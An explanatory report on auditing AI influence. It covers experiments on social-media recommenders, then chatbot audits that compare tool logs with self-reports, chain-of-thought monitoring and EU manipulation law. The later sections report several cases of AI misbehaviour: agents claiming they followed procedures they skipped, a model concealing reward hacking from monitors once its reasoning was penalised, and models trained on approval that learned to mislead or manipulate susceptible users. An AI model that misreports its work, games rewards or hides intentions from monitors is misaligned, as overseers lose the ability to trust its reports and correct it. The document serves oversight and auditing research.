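A feed also influences people differently from an assistant. People write most of the posts, and an AI system called a recommender chooses which ones each user sees and in what order. Suppose a user reads 50 posts a day out of 1,000 available. The recommender could fill those 50 places with political quarrels or with gardening tips, and a moderator who checked each post separately might find nothing wrong in either case. Because the recommender influences the user by selecting posts, an auditor has to compare the feed with another that the same user could have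 been shown.

Outsiders have three main methods, none of which depends on the data access that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large platforms.

| Method | What the auditor observes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | The feed an invented user gets | How the recommender responds to a user's behaviour |
| Donated data | What real users saw and did | Patterns in real use, but not their causes |
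| Re-ranking by browser extension | Real users' feeds, behaviour and survey answers | How a change to the feed affects its readers |

### Accounts that imitate users

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used test accounts to find out how much control people have over TikTok's main feed, which adapts to how long they watch each video. Software operated the app on simulated phones, and the researchers studied three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting.

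1. One account searched for cooking videos and watched the first 25 results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those about cooking to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. A comparison account skipped everything.
2. The researchers copied the first account by replaying its viewing history to TikTok from new accounts. Over the next 200 videos, some copies marked cooking videos "Not Interested" and others just skipped them.
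3. For a final 200 videos, half of these copies went back to watching cooking videos, while the other half carried on as before.

Kaplan and colleagues ran the test five times for each topic. Skipping and "Not Interested" both reduced the number of unwanted videos, and "Not Interested" usually worked better. But when accounts started watching the topic again, it often came to dominate their feeds, especially if the topic was cooking or fitness.

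Copying an account gives an auditor something close to a true counterfactual. The auditor can use the two copies differently from the same starting point, so a consistent difference between their feeds shows how the recommender responded, though not what a person would have done. Someone trying to stop gambling might start again when the betting videos return, might delete the app, or might never find the "Not Interested" button, which TikTok puts in the Share menu or behind a long press.

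The results also depend on how well the software imitates a person. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) first used test accounts that passively watched left-leaning or right-leaning election videos, which was not enough to personalise their feeds politically. An audit that tested only passive viewing might have wrongly concluded that TikTok doesn't adapt to a user's politics.

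People don't always follow recommendations, so a test account that only clicks on them can misrepresent how people find videos. Although researchers once suspected that YouTube's recommender drew users towards ever more extreme videos, later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, which such an account would never use.

Audits need repeating because platforms keep changing their recommenders, and test accounts are cheap enough to make regular audits possible. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites a study that found that earlier TikTok audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings were valid only for a short time.

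### Data from real users

In data donation, people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, a right under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and give it to researchers. The researchers can combine this data with survey answers. It can cover years of real use, including use on a phone. But people who volunteer their data may differ from other users, and a viewing history doesn't include the posts that the recommender left out.

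Donated data can't show what a person would have believed with a different feed. Someone who watches many angry videos may have become angrier because of them, or may have been angry already. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) advises auditors who lack a platform's cooperation to report only "bounded, correlational conclusions". This is good advice for donated data, but too strict for audits in which researchers control what changes, as with copied accounts or re-ranked feeds.

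### What Twitter's ranking added

Collecting a second feed for each user makes the data more informative. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it.

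A browser extension saved the first ten tweets in each participant's engagement feed and covered the screen so that the participant couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without labels showing which feed each came from. The table gives the difference between the feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means the engagement feed scored higher.

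| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| How partisan the tweet was | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

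Participants slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Usage figures would not have shown this because, according to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the platform.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed, but mainly because fewer came from the opposing political side and fewer were hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opposing side stayed about the same. Giving people what they say they want could therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. The test was limited because each feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter's recommender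 had already selected.

The study is strong evidence about what the ranking selected, beyond the effect of people's own choices of whom to follow. Its evidence about how the tweets affected readers is weaker, because the survey made them read tweets they might otherwise have scrolled past. They also rated their feelings right after each tweet, and the study didn't measure whether those feelings lasted.

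### Switching the algorithm on and off

Longer experiments suggest that even a chronological feed is not a neutral comparison. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed.

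Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current affairs in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who already used the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect.

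Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after switching it off, so the activists' posts also appeared in their chronological feeds. This may partly explain why large experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effect from switching the algorithm off. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own comparison, since Twitter's recommender had helped shape whom participants followed. An auditor who finds no change after switching a recommender off therefore can't conclude that it never had an effect.

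The contrast between the two groups is less certain than it looks. Based on the published figures, the difference between the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off is not statistically significant for the Trump question (p ≈ 0.10) and is only just significant for negative views of Ukraine's president (p ≈ 0.04). People who had chosen the chronological feed, which wasn't X's default, may also respond differently from other users.

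### Re-ranking hostile posts

Switching the whole algorithm on or off doesn't show which part of the feed matters. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election that reranked only posts expressing partisan animosity. The experiment tested the effect on affective polarisation, which means hostility towards supporters of the opposing party.

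Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these counted as hostile. The server moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added hostile posts from other participants' feeds for another. Each group had its own control group with unchanged feeds. The study lasted ten days, and the researchers used the first three to measure participants' normal use.

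Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100, both in surveys before and after the experiment and in short questions placed in the feed.

| Compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
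| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger on a 100-point scale, in the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

Because participants were randomly assigned, the re-ranking caused these differences unless they arose by chance. The intervals around the final results are wide (0.2 to 4.1 degrees for fewer hostile posts and −4.8 to −0.2 for more), so the true effects could be very small. Piccardi and colleagues describe the two effects as symmetric, which is odd because exposure changed four times as much in one group as in the other. The added posts may have had more effect per post, since the researchers chose ones that matched the reader's politics, or the similar results may be a coincidence. The changes in emotion no longer showed up in the survey after the experiment.

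Asking participants would not have revealed the influence. About 74% said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. Some of these people were in the control groups, so they had nothing to notice. But Northeastern University quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, as saying users "can't notice anything in terms of the reranking".

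### A six-month follow-up on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, though it was larger and found a smaller effect. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or to have an extension alter them in one of five ways, for up to six months around the same election. Two of the altered feeds promoted constructive posts, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third added news from a range of sources. The last two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts that supporters of both parties were likely to value.

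On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Stray and colleagues compare this fall with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment, but that figure measured only warmth towards the other party. Part of the 1.5-degree fall came from people cooling towards their own party, so they must have warmed to the other by less than that. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that the questions placed in the feed, which had shown the larger effect for Piccardi and colleagues, showed no effect this time.

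The reduction in polarisation also only just passed the usual significance threshold, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If the new rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. The estimated effects of all five alternatives were in the same direction, but this is weaker support than it seems because Stray and colleagues compared them all with the same control group.

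However, the experiment probably understates what a platform could achieve by changing its own recommender. The extension worked only on desktops, while most people use social media on their phones. It also couldn't change how people tailor their posts to rank well.

Users reported slightly worse experiences even though their hostility fell. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X.

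Re-ranking tests are expensive. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2024), which invited researchers to propose rankings, put the cost of testing each one at about $50,000, mostly to recruit and pay participants. An auditor who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.03 standard deviations would need about 17,400 people per group. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers would cut this to about 6,300 if those answers correlated at 0.8 with the later ones. Re-ranking is therefore better suited to occasional studies that establish which content affects people. Regular audits could then measure how much of that content a feed contains, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest for chatbot behaviour.

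### The Cognitive Drift Index

In *Auditing cognitive drift in AI-driven recommendation*, Li and Zhu (2025) propose a cheaper audit that needs no experiment. They define cognitive drift as the way long exposure to a feed slowly changes how people direct their attention and judge information. Their Cognitive Drift Index averages three scores between 0 and 1 for each successive batch of videos.

| Component | Calculation | Invented example |
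|---|---|---|
| Emotional drift | Change in the average emotional tone from one batch to the next, smoothed over a few batches | Tone moves from 0.50 to 0.40, giving 0.10 |
| Tag homogeneity | For each pair of videos, shared tags divided by all the different tags on the two videos, then averaged over all pairs | Two videos share two of four tags, giving 0.50 |
| Selective salience | How unevenly clicks and viewing time are spread across categories | Four categories get 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of attention, giving 0.36 |

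The last figure is the sum of the four squared shares, 0.52, rescaled so that equal shares score 0 and a single category scores 1: (0.52 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.36. The index for this example would be (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.36) ÷ 3 = 0.32.

Li and Zhu tried the index on public health videos collected between June and September 2023. They sorted the videos into professional information, advice from personal experience, product promotion, and unscientific or alarming content. The index averaged 0.58 for videos that people found by searching, 0.63 for those recommended shortly after a search, and 0.72 for those from a purely recommended feed.

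They also rescale the index and suggest actions for three score ranges. A platform might add a "Why am I seeing this?" prompt at around 0.60, require more varied content at around 0.70, and temporarily limit highly emotional videos above 0.80.

The index measures the feed much more than the people using it. Emotional drift and tag homogeneity come entirely from the videos. Selective salience uses clicks and viewing time, but these show what people paid attention to, not what they came to believe, so the index would be the same whether a viewer laughed at a false cancer cure or believed it. Li and Zhu acknowledge that they did not follow individuals and can't make causal claims about them.

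The index can be misleading even as a description of content. A feed that is equally frightening every day has an emotional drift of zero. A patient who watches only videos by qualified doctors gets the same maximum score for selective salience as one who watches only videos about miracle cures.

The name "drift" also doesn't fit the results. Drift should grow as people see more videos, but Li and Zhu found no significant change over successive batches (p = 0.41). They conclude that the way videos reach people matters more than repetition. A simpler explanation is that the index describes how varied a feed is, which needn't change as someone watches.

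Li and Zhu's numbers need checking. They report average component scores of about 0.10, 0.13 and 0.18, which would give an index of about 0.14, not 0.58 to 0.72. Their method lets auditors rescale the components, which might explain the gap, but then a score of 0.72 depends on the rescaling as well as on the feed. They based the bands on a simulation in which they assumed that recommended videos have more similar tags and attract more attention, so it couldn't test that assumption. The simulation also involved no people, so it couldn't show whether a score of 0.80 harms anyone.

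A platform could still use the three components separately as a warning that its feed has become more repetitive. To justify calling the score cognitive drift, researchers would have to re-rank real feeds to raise or lower it, then test whether users' beliefs or attention changed. Piccardi and colleagues have already run this kind of test for hostile posts, so the share of hostile posts in a feed is currently a better-supported measure.

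### Private conversations

Chatbots are harder to audit in these ways because they write a new reply for each user instead of ordering existing posts, so they have no equivalent of a chronological feed. An auditor has to choose another baseline, such as a different model or the same model without information about the user, and the result will depend on that choice.

Of the methods for auditing feeds from outside the platform, data donation is the easiest to apply to AI assistants. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed ChatGPT histories that 80 users had requested from OpenAI and donated. They studied memories, the notes that ChatGPT saves about a user to personalise later replies. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the 2,050 memories without an explicit request from the user. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers looked for words such as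 "remember" and "save" and could have missed requests in other words. About half of the memories contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions.

Researchers could use these memories to copy accounts on a chatbot. With a donor's permission, they could load the donor's memories into one new account, leave another blank and ask the chatbot from both accounts whether to accept a risky job offer. They would have to ask many times, because a chatbot's answers to the same question vary. A consistent difference between the accounts would show that the memories had changed the advice, but not that the donor would have followed it.

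A browser extension could in principle show how people respond to flattery by removing it from a random half of replies before users read them. This would be more intrusive than moving a post down a feed, because the researchers would be rewriting advice that someone might act on. The extension could mistakenly delete a warning about a medicine along with a compliment, so it would be safer to start with one that only changed the order of the options in a reply.

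## Inspecting the AI system's own process

An auditor with access to the AI system can also examine how it produced its advice. Suppose the accounts department's assistant keeps recommending the same supplier. Someone may have told it to, it may have skipped the other quotes, or its training may have favoured recommendations that clerks tend to approve. The auditor would need to look in a different place for evidence of each.

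| What the auditor inspects | What it could reveal about an attempt to steer the clerk |
|---|---|
| Instructions given to the model | An order to list one supplier first |
| Written reasoning | A plan to leave out a cheaper quote |
| Records of actions | The assistant opened only one of five quotes |
| Training rewards | The developer rewarded approval or sales |
| Internal activity | The model classes this clerk as trusting and gives them fewer alternatives |

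Instructions are the easiest of these to interpret. Anyone who had read the hidden instructions in the analysts' trial would have known which options the agent was going to favour. The auditor needs the exact text the model received, including anything the software added from saved memories or retrieved documents.

A bias that nobody intended may not show up in any of these places. Even when its instructions assigned it no lean, the agent in the analysts' trial nearly always chose the same options, a preference that became visible only over repeated runs. It had no need to write down a plan, because it could present each option as the best one, and its actions would look like an ordinary analysis. The developer probably never rewarded a particular way of weighting farms, and the model's internal activity might look the same for a habit as for a considered judgement.

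### Promises and tool logs

Records of an AI's actions are most useful when compared with its own account of its work. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared the two in experiments covering 2,031 sessions. In the main experiment, Shin asked six models to check 50 files one at a time. The models could open each file individually or use a batch tool to process them all in a single call. Shin worded the request in four ways and ran each version ten times per model. The table shows how often the models followed the procedure.

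| Model | Plain request | Explicit ban on batch reading | Urgent deadline | "As a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 48% | 62% |

When given the plain request, the models agreed to the procedure at least 90% of the time and never followed it. Shin calls the difference between the two rates the compliance gap. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions but used the batch tool every time, so its gap was 100 percentage points.

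The 0% applies only to the plain request, though. An explicit ban on batch reading raised compliance to 90% or more in four of the six models. Shin blames training that rewards what a model writes and ignores what it does. This may well contribute, but rewording the request raised Claude Sonnet 4's compliance from 0% to 100% without retraining. Shin also claims to prove that such training makes the gap inevitable, but the proof shows only that an equally rewarded model could serve the user better, not that every model trained this way will break its promises.

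Compliance also varied widely between tasks. On average, models followed the instruction to record a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions, but followed the instruction to mask personal data before analysing it in only 4%. The masking task had no batch tool, so the availability of a shortcut can't explain that failure. In the file task, removing the batch tools raised compliance from 0% to 75%, partly because it left the models fewer ways to disobey. One corrective message fixed the problem in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it.

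Shin then asked ten people without special expertise to judge from the text alone whether agents had followed the procedure. The main result excludes one person who had seen information about the tools. The majority of the other nine recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions, but a group that suspected every agent would get the same result and would also catch every broken promise. The nine people's lack of agreement is better evidence that the text was not enough to judge compliance. They scored 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

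AI judges that read the same text averaged 40% to 53% correct. Guessing among the three possible verdicts would give about 33%, so the text provided some information. Scoring from the logs was at least 95% accurate, but on a simpler version of the question with two possible verdicts.

An AI system that misreports its own process can influence people even when its results contain no mistakes. If it tells a clerk "I opened all 50 invoices" when it didn't, the clerk has a reason not to open them.

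An organisation can run this check regularly without the developer's help if it keeps its own logs. Whenever the assistant claims to have compared a bank account number with the supplier's record, software can search the logs to see whether the assistant opened that record. If an auditor checks 300 random claims and finds no mismatch, the true mismatch rate is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ 300). The models Shin tested are now old, so their rates may not apply to current agents, but the comparison works for any agent with logged actions.

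An AI system, like a clerk, can open a file without its contents affecting the decision. To check whether they did, the auditor can change the account number in a test copy and see whether the recommendation changes. Shin planted errors in the files for a similar purpose.

The 97% figure for recorded reasons has the same weakness. It shows that the models wrote reasons down, but those reasons may not be what determined their choices. In Anthropic's trial, analysts gave competent reasons for choices that a coin flip had largely decided.

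### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

Many models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable if a particular reader, human or AI, can use it to detect a particular behaviour more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common verdict.

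If an assistant wrote, "This supplier pays commission, so list it first," an auditor could catch the bias from that sentence even if it left out half of what determined the ranking. A perfectly faithful account of a complicated tax calculation, however, might be no use to an auditor who couldn't follow it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often treat evidence for either faithfulness or monitorability as evidence for the other. They report two studies in which the evidence for the two properties diverged.

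In the first, the open model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. Li and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with the written step of identifying a flaw. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence (p = 0.051) that the written step corresponded to something the model used.

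Three AI judges then assessed the model's analyses. They had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, yet they gave the right overall verdict only 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across the three models in the study, the judges marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. They unanimously accepted an explanation of a memory error that could not have happened. Two people with the same materials agreed moderately well, so the judges' failure is weak evidence about whether the reasoning was faithful.

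The second study is closer to the problem of hidden influence, although it tested influence on a model rather than on people. DeepSeek-14B answered 398 exam questions with and without a note stating that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. With the note, it gave that wrong answer 112 times, including on 48 questions it had answered correctly without the note. In a test of 22 cases, an AI monitor correctly separated the changed answers from the unchanged ones. A rule based only on the final answers, without the reasoning, did equally well.

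Li and colleagues then tried to find where in the model the note took effect. They copied internal activity from a run without the note into a run with it, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer came back:

recovery = (preference after copying − preference with the note) ÷ (preference without the note − preference with the note)

If the model preferred the right answer by 4 points without the note, the wrong one by 2 with it, and the right one by 1 after copying, then copying would have restored 3 of the 6 points lost, a recovery of 50%. Seven tests of this kind found no compact site that controlled the effect. One early scan looked promising, but the result disappeared in stricter tests. The effect may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too crude to find a compact site.

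The researchers knew the note mattered because they had compared answers with and without it. An auditor could do the same with the purchasing assistant. Removing a badge reading "industry leader" from a random half of the quotes would show whether the badge sways the assistant's recommendations, even if its reasoning never mentions the badge.

Customers may not be able to see the original reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that a provider's summary of it can leave out hesitations and make the argument look more coherent than it was, though they did not test any provider's summaries.

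### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Written reasoning is still worth reading. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) examined reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score without doing the intended task, for example by rigging a test so that faulty code passes. An AI monitor that read the model's reasoning could catch this far more effectively than one that saw only its actions and outputs. The monitor could be weaker than the model it monitored.

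The method works less well if training has discouraged the model from mentioning its shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%.

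If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start had become 126 by the end. The model left about 11 of the 100 unmentioned, compared with 46 of the 126. The number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, so the model seems mainly to have used fewer telltale words. An auditor who searched the reasoning for those words would have reported a great improvement while the behaviour got worse.

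In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning hacking when the grader could see its reasoning, although the evidence comes from a small run that didn't contribute to any production model. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

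Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to training pressure in around 8% of episodes. OpenAI had already shown the danger by applying such pressure on purpose. Its models learned to hide their intentions once the pressure was strong enough, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

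Reasoning can become misleading even when training doesn't penalise the model for admitting to shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a training setting that penalised a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The model learned to hack the reward, while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps.

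An auditor should therefore ask the developer whether the reasoning ever affected the model's rewards, and in what share of training. If the reasoning contains a plan to mislead the clerk, that is strong evidence of a problem whatever the developer answers. Finding no such plan is only weak evidence that there is no problem, especially when the concern is influence on people. A coding shortcut is a specific act that a model may mention, but one-sided advice can come from reasoning that reads like an honest attempt to help.

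### Rewards for approval

A model's training rewards can show why it might mislead people even when no conversation contains a plan to do so. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models in a standard way, using human approval as the reward, and gave people a few minutes to check each answer. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often (by about 24 percentage points for questions on a long text and 18 points for programming tasks), but the models were no better at the tasks. A detection method that had worked on deliberately deceptive models did not work on these, which nobody had meant to make misleading.

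In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate those users and behave normally with everyone else. An auditor who sampled 50 of these users at random would have had a 36% chance of missing every susceptible one (0.98⁵⁰).

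Both experiments used models that are now old, and the second had no human users, so they show what rewarding approval can do rather than what current products do. Later work has found less dramatic effects of similar incentives. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11 points on prompts where users stated a belief. Developers who train for warmth presumably don't intend the model to agree with users' mistakes.

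*Position* (2026) argues that rewarding affirmation teaches models to confuse emotional support with endorsement. It cites families of people with delusions who said their relatives had come to treat ordinary supportive phrases as part of the proof that the assistant agreed with them. The thumbs-up signal in OpenAI's GPT-4o update fits this account, but Sharma and colleagues' test of a preference model doesn't, so rewarding approval may not have the same effect in every system.

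Reward records are most useful for deciding what to test. If the developer rewarded approval, the auditor can check whether the assistant contradicts users who are wrong. If the developer rewarded time spent, the auditor can check how the assistant responds when someone wants to leave. A customer can't obtain these records without the developer's cooperation, and even a complete set wouldn't rule out side effects like those of training for warmth.

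### The model's picture of its user

An assistant that treats susceptible users differently must somehow distinguish them from others. Researchers have begun to look for these distinctions inside models. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied 13 user attributes, including income, education and trust in AI, in three small open models. Their method has three steps:

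1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The researchers record the probability it gives to each option.
2. A small added component compresses the model's internal activity after reading the conversation into 128 numbers.
3. The researchers insert those numbers into a second copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation. They adjust the component until the second copy answers the questions as the first did.

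The second copy receives nothing else from the conversation, so the 128 numbers must contain the model's representation of the user. Researchers can read or edit this representation. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing it switched the model's answer about the chosen attribute in 78% of tests, compared with 21% for editing the original internal activity and 13% for a random change. Lowering the user's inferred income produced cheaper travel suggestions, and changing the inferred intent altered whether the model refused the same harmful request.

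An auditor could use this to raise the model's estimate of how much a user trusts AI and see whether it then offers fewer alternatives or warnings. Holmov and colleagues don't report such a test. The test would need careful controls, because changing one attribute also switched answers about the others 37% of the time on average. The picture of the user also comes from questions that force the model to choose an answer, so it may include guesses the model would never make in ordinary use.

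Holmov and colleagues also found that an older kind of detector didn't transfer well to natural conversations. Trained on prompts in which users stated or strongly hinted at their attributes, it scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on those conversations in Llama-3.1-8B. An auditor who tests a detector only on prompts like "Hi, I'm a retired teacher" will overestimate how well it works in natural conversations.

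Even a high score on real conversations can mislead. Researchers usually read internal activity with a probe, a simple program that learns to predict something, such as a user's age, from that activity. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, points out that the user's words may already give the answer away. Garg compares each probe with a floor, which is how well simple inputs predict the answer, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input can predict it:

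share recovered = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

A probe's score should be compared with how well the user's wording alone predicts the same thing. Suppose a probe for trust in AI scores 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.75. If wording alone scores 0.10, the probe covers 77% of the range between that baseline and the ceiling. If wording alone scores 0.55, it covers only 25%. Garg found that wording predicts users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status about as well as published probes do. Those probes therefore don't prove that the model has an internal representation of its user, though it may still have one. Holmov and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed the internal activity and saw the advice change.

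These methods aren't ready for routine audits. They require access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial assistants don't have. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that a model's inferences about its user are hard to locate because they have no fixed position in the text it processes. The model's written reasoning may not reveal them either. Holmov and colleagues cite work in which leading models adapted to a user's inferred identity but rarely mentioned it.

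### From a cause to its effect

An auditor can find a cause without knowing how much it changed people's decisions. In the analysts' trial, the hidden instructions worked the same way for every decision, yet the agent's lean had much less effect on the final recommendation than on the earlier choices. An auditor with every instruction, log and line of reasoning could not have calculated either effect, because both depended on facts about the analysts, such as what they already thought and how much they still had to decide.

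*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. A low score for manipulative techniques wouldn't show that a model has little influence, since the analysts' agent used only honest arguments.

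If the auditor finds an instruction to favour one supplier, the company should delete it even if it never changed a decision. To estimate how many orders it affected, the auditor could give clerks copies of old cases and randomly choose whether the assistant advising on each case has the instruction. The test might show that most clerks would have picked that supplier anyway, or that the company might have overpaid for a year.

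## What laws and audit practice ask for

Most AI rules concern the system, its documentation or the people who supervise it. A company that finds a hidden instruction in its purchasing assistant will probably delete it, but few rules would require the company to work out how many orders the instruction changed. The European Union has gone further than most jurisdictions towards regulating effects on people, through its AI Act and its Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms.

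In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the regulation did not postpone the existing prohibitions or the duties on general-purpose models.

| EU rule | When it applies | What it makes people examine |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (AI Act, Article 5(1)(a)) | Since February 2025 | The technique, its effect on decisions and the harm |
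| Duties on the most capable general-purpose models (AI Act) | Since August 2025 | What the model could do and how its developer manages the risk |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems (AI Act, Article 14) | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Whether the design lets people supervise the system |
| Risk assessments and audits of large platforms (DSA) | Already | Risks to users and the platform's response to them |

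### The ban on harmful manipulation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision people would not otherwise have made.
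4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding, and authorities have to assess each case separately.

The phrase "would not otherwise have made" describes a counterfactual, so a randomised trial is the most direct evidence for it. But a high flip rate alone would not prove a breach. The agent in the analysts' trial changed many decisions, yet it used honest arguments for defensible options and harmed nobody. However, the analysts lacked an understanding of how the AI system might affect their behaviour, which the European Commission considers part of an informed decision.

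The guidelines also give misdirection as an example of a subliminal technique, in which an AI system draws attention to one thing so that people don't notice another. For example, an insurance chatbot might keep a customer talking about the price whenever the policy's exclusion for heart disease is on the screen. Its instructions or transcripts could reveal the technique. A trial that displayed the exclusion prominently to a random half of customers could show whether the others would still have bought the policy if they had noticed the exclusion. Their unpaid hospital bills would be evidence of harm.

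An authority doesn't have to wait for those bills, because the effect and the harm only need to be likely. It also doesn't have to prove that anyone intended them. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they can "game" training on human feedback. The models trained on simulated users learned such techniques this way. The ban is therefore broader than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires both intent and success. It can also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist, which might include some guilt trips.

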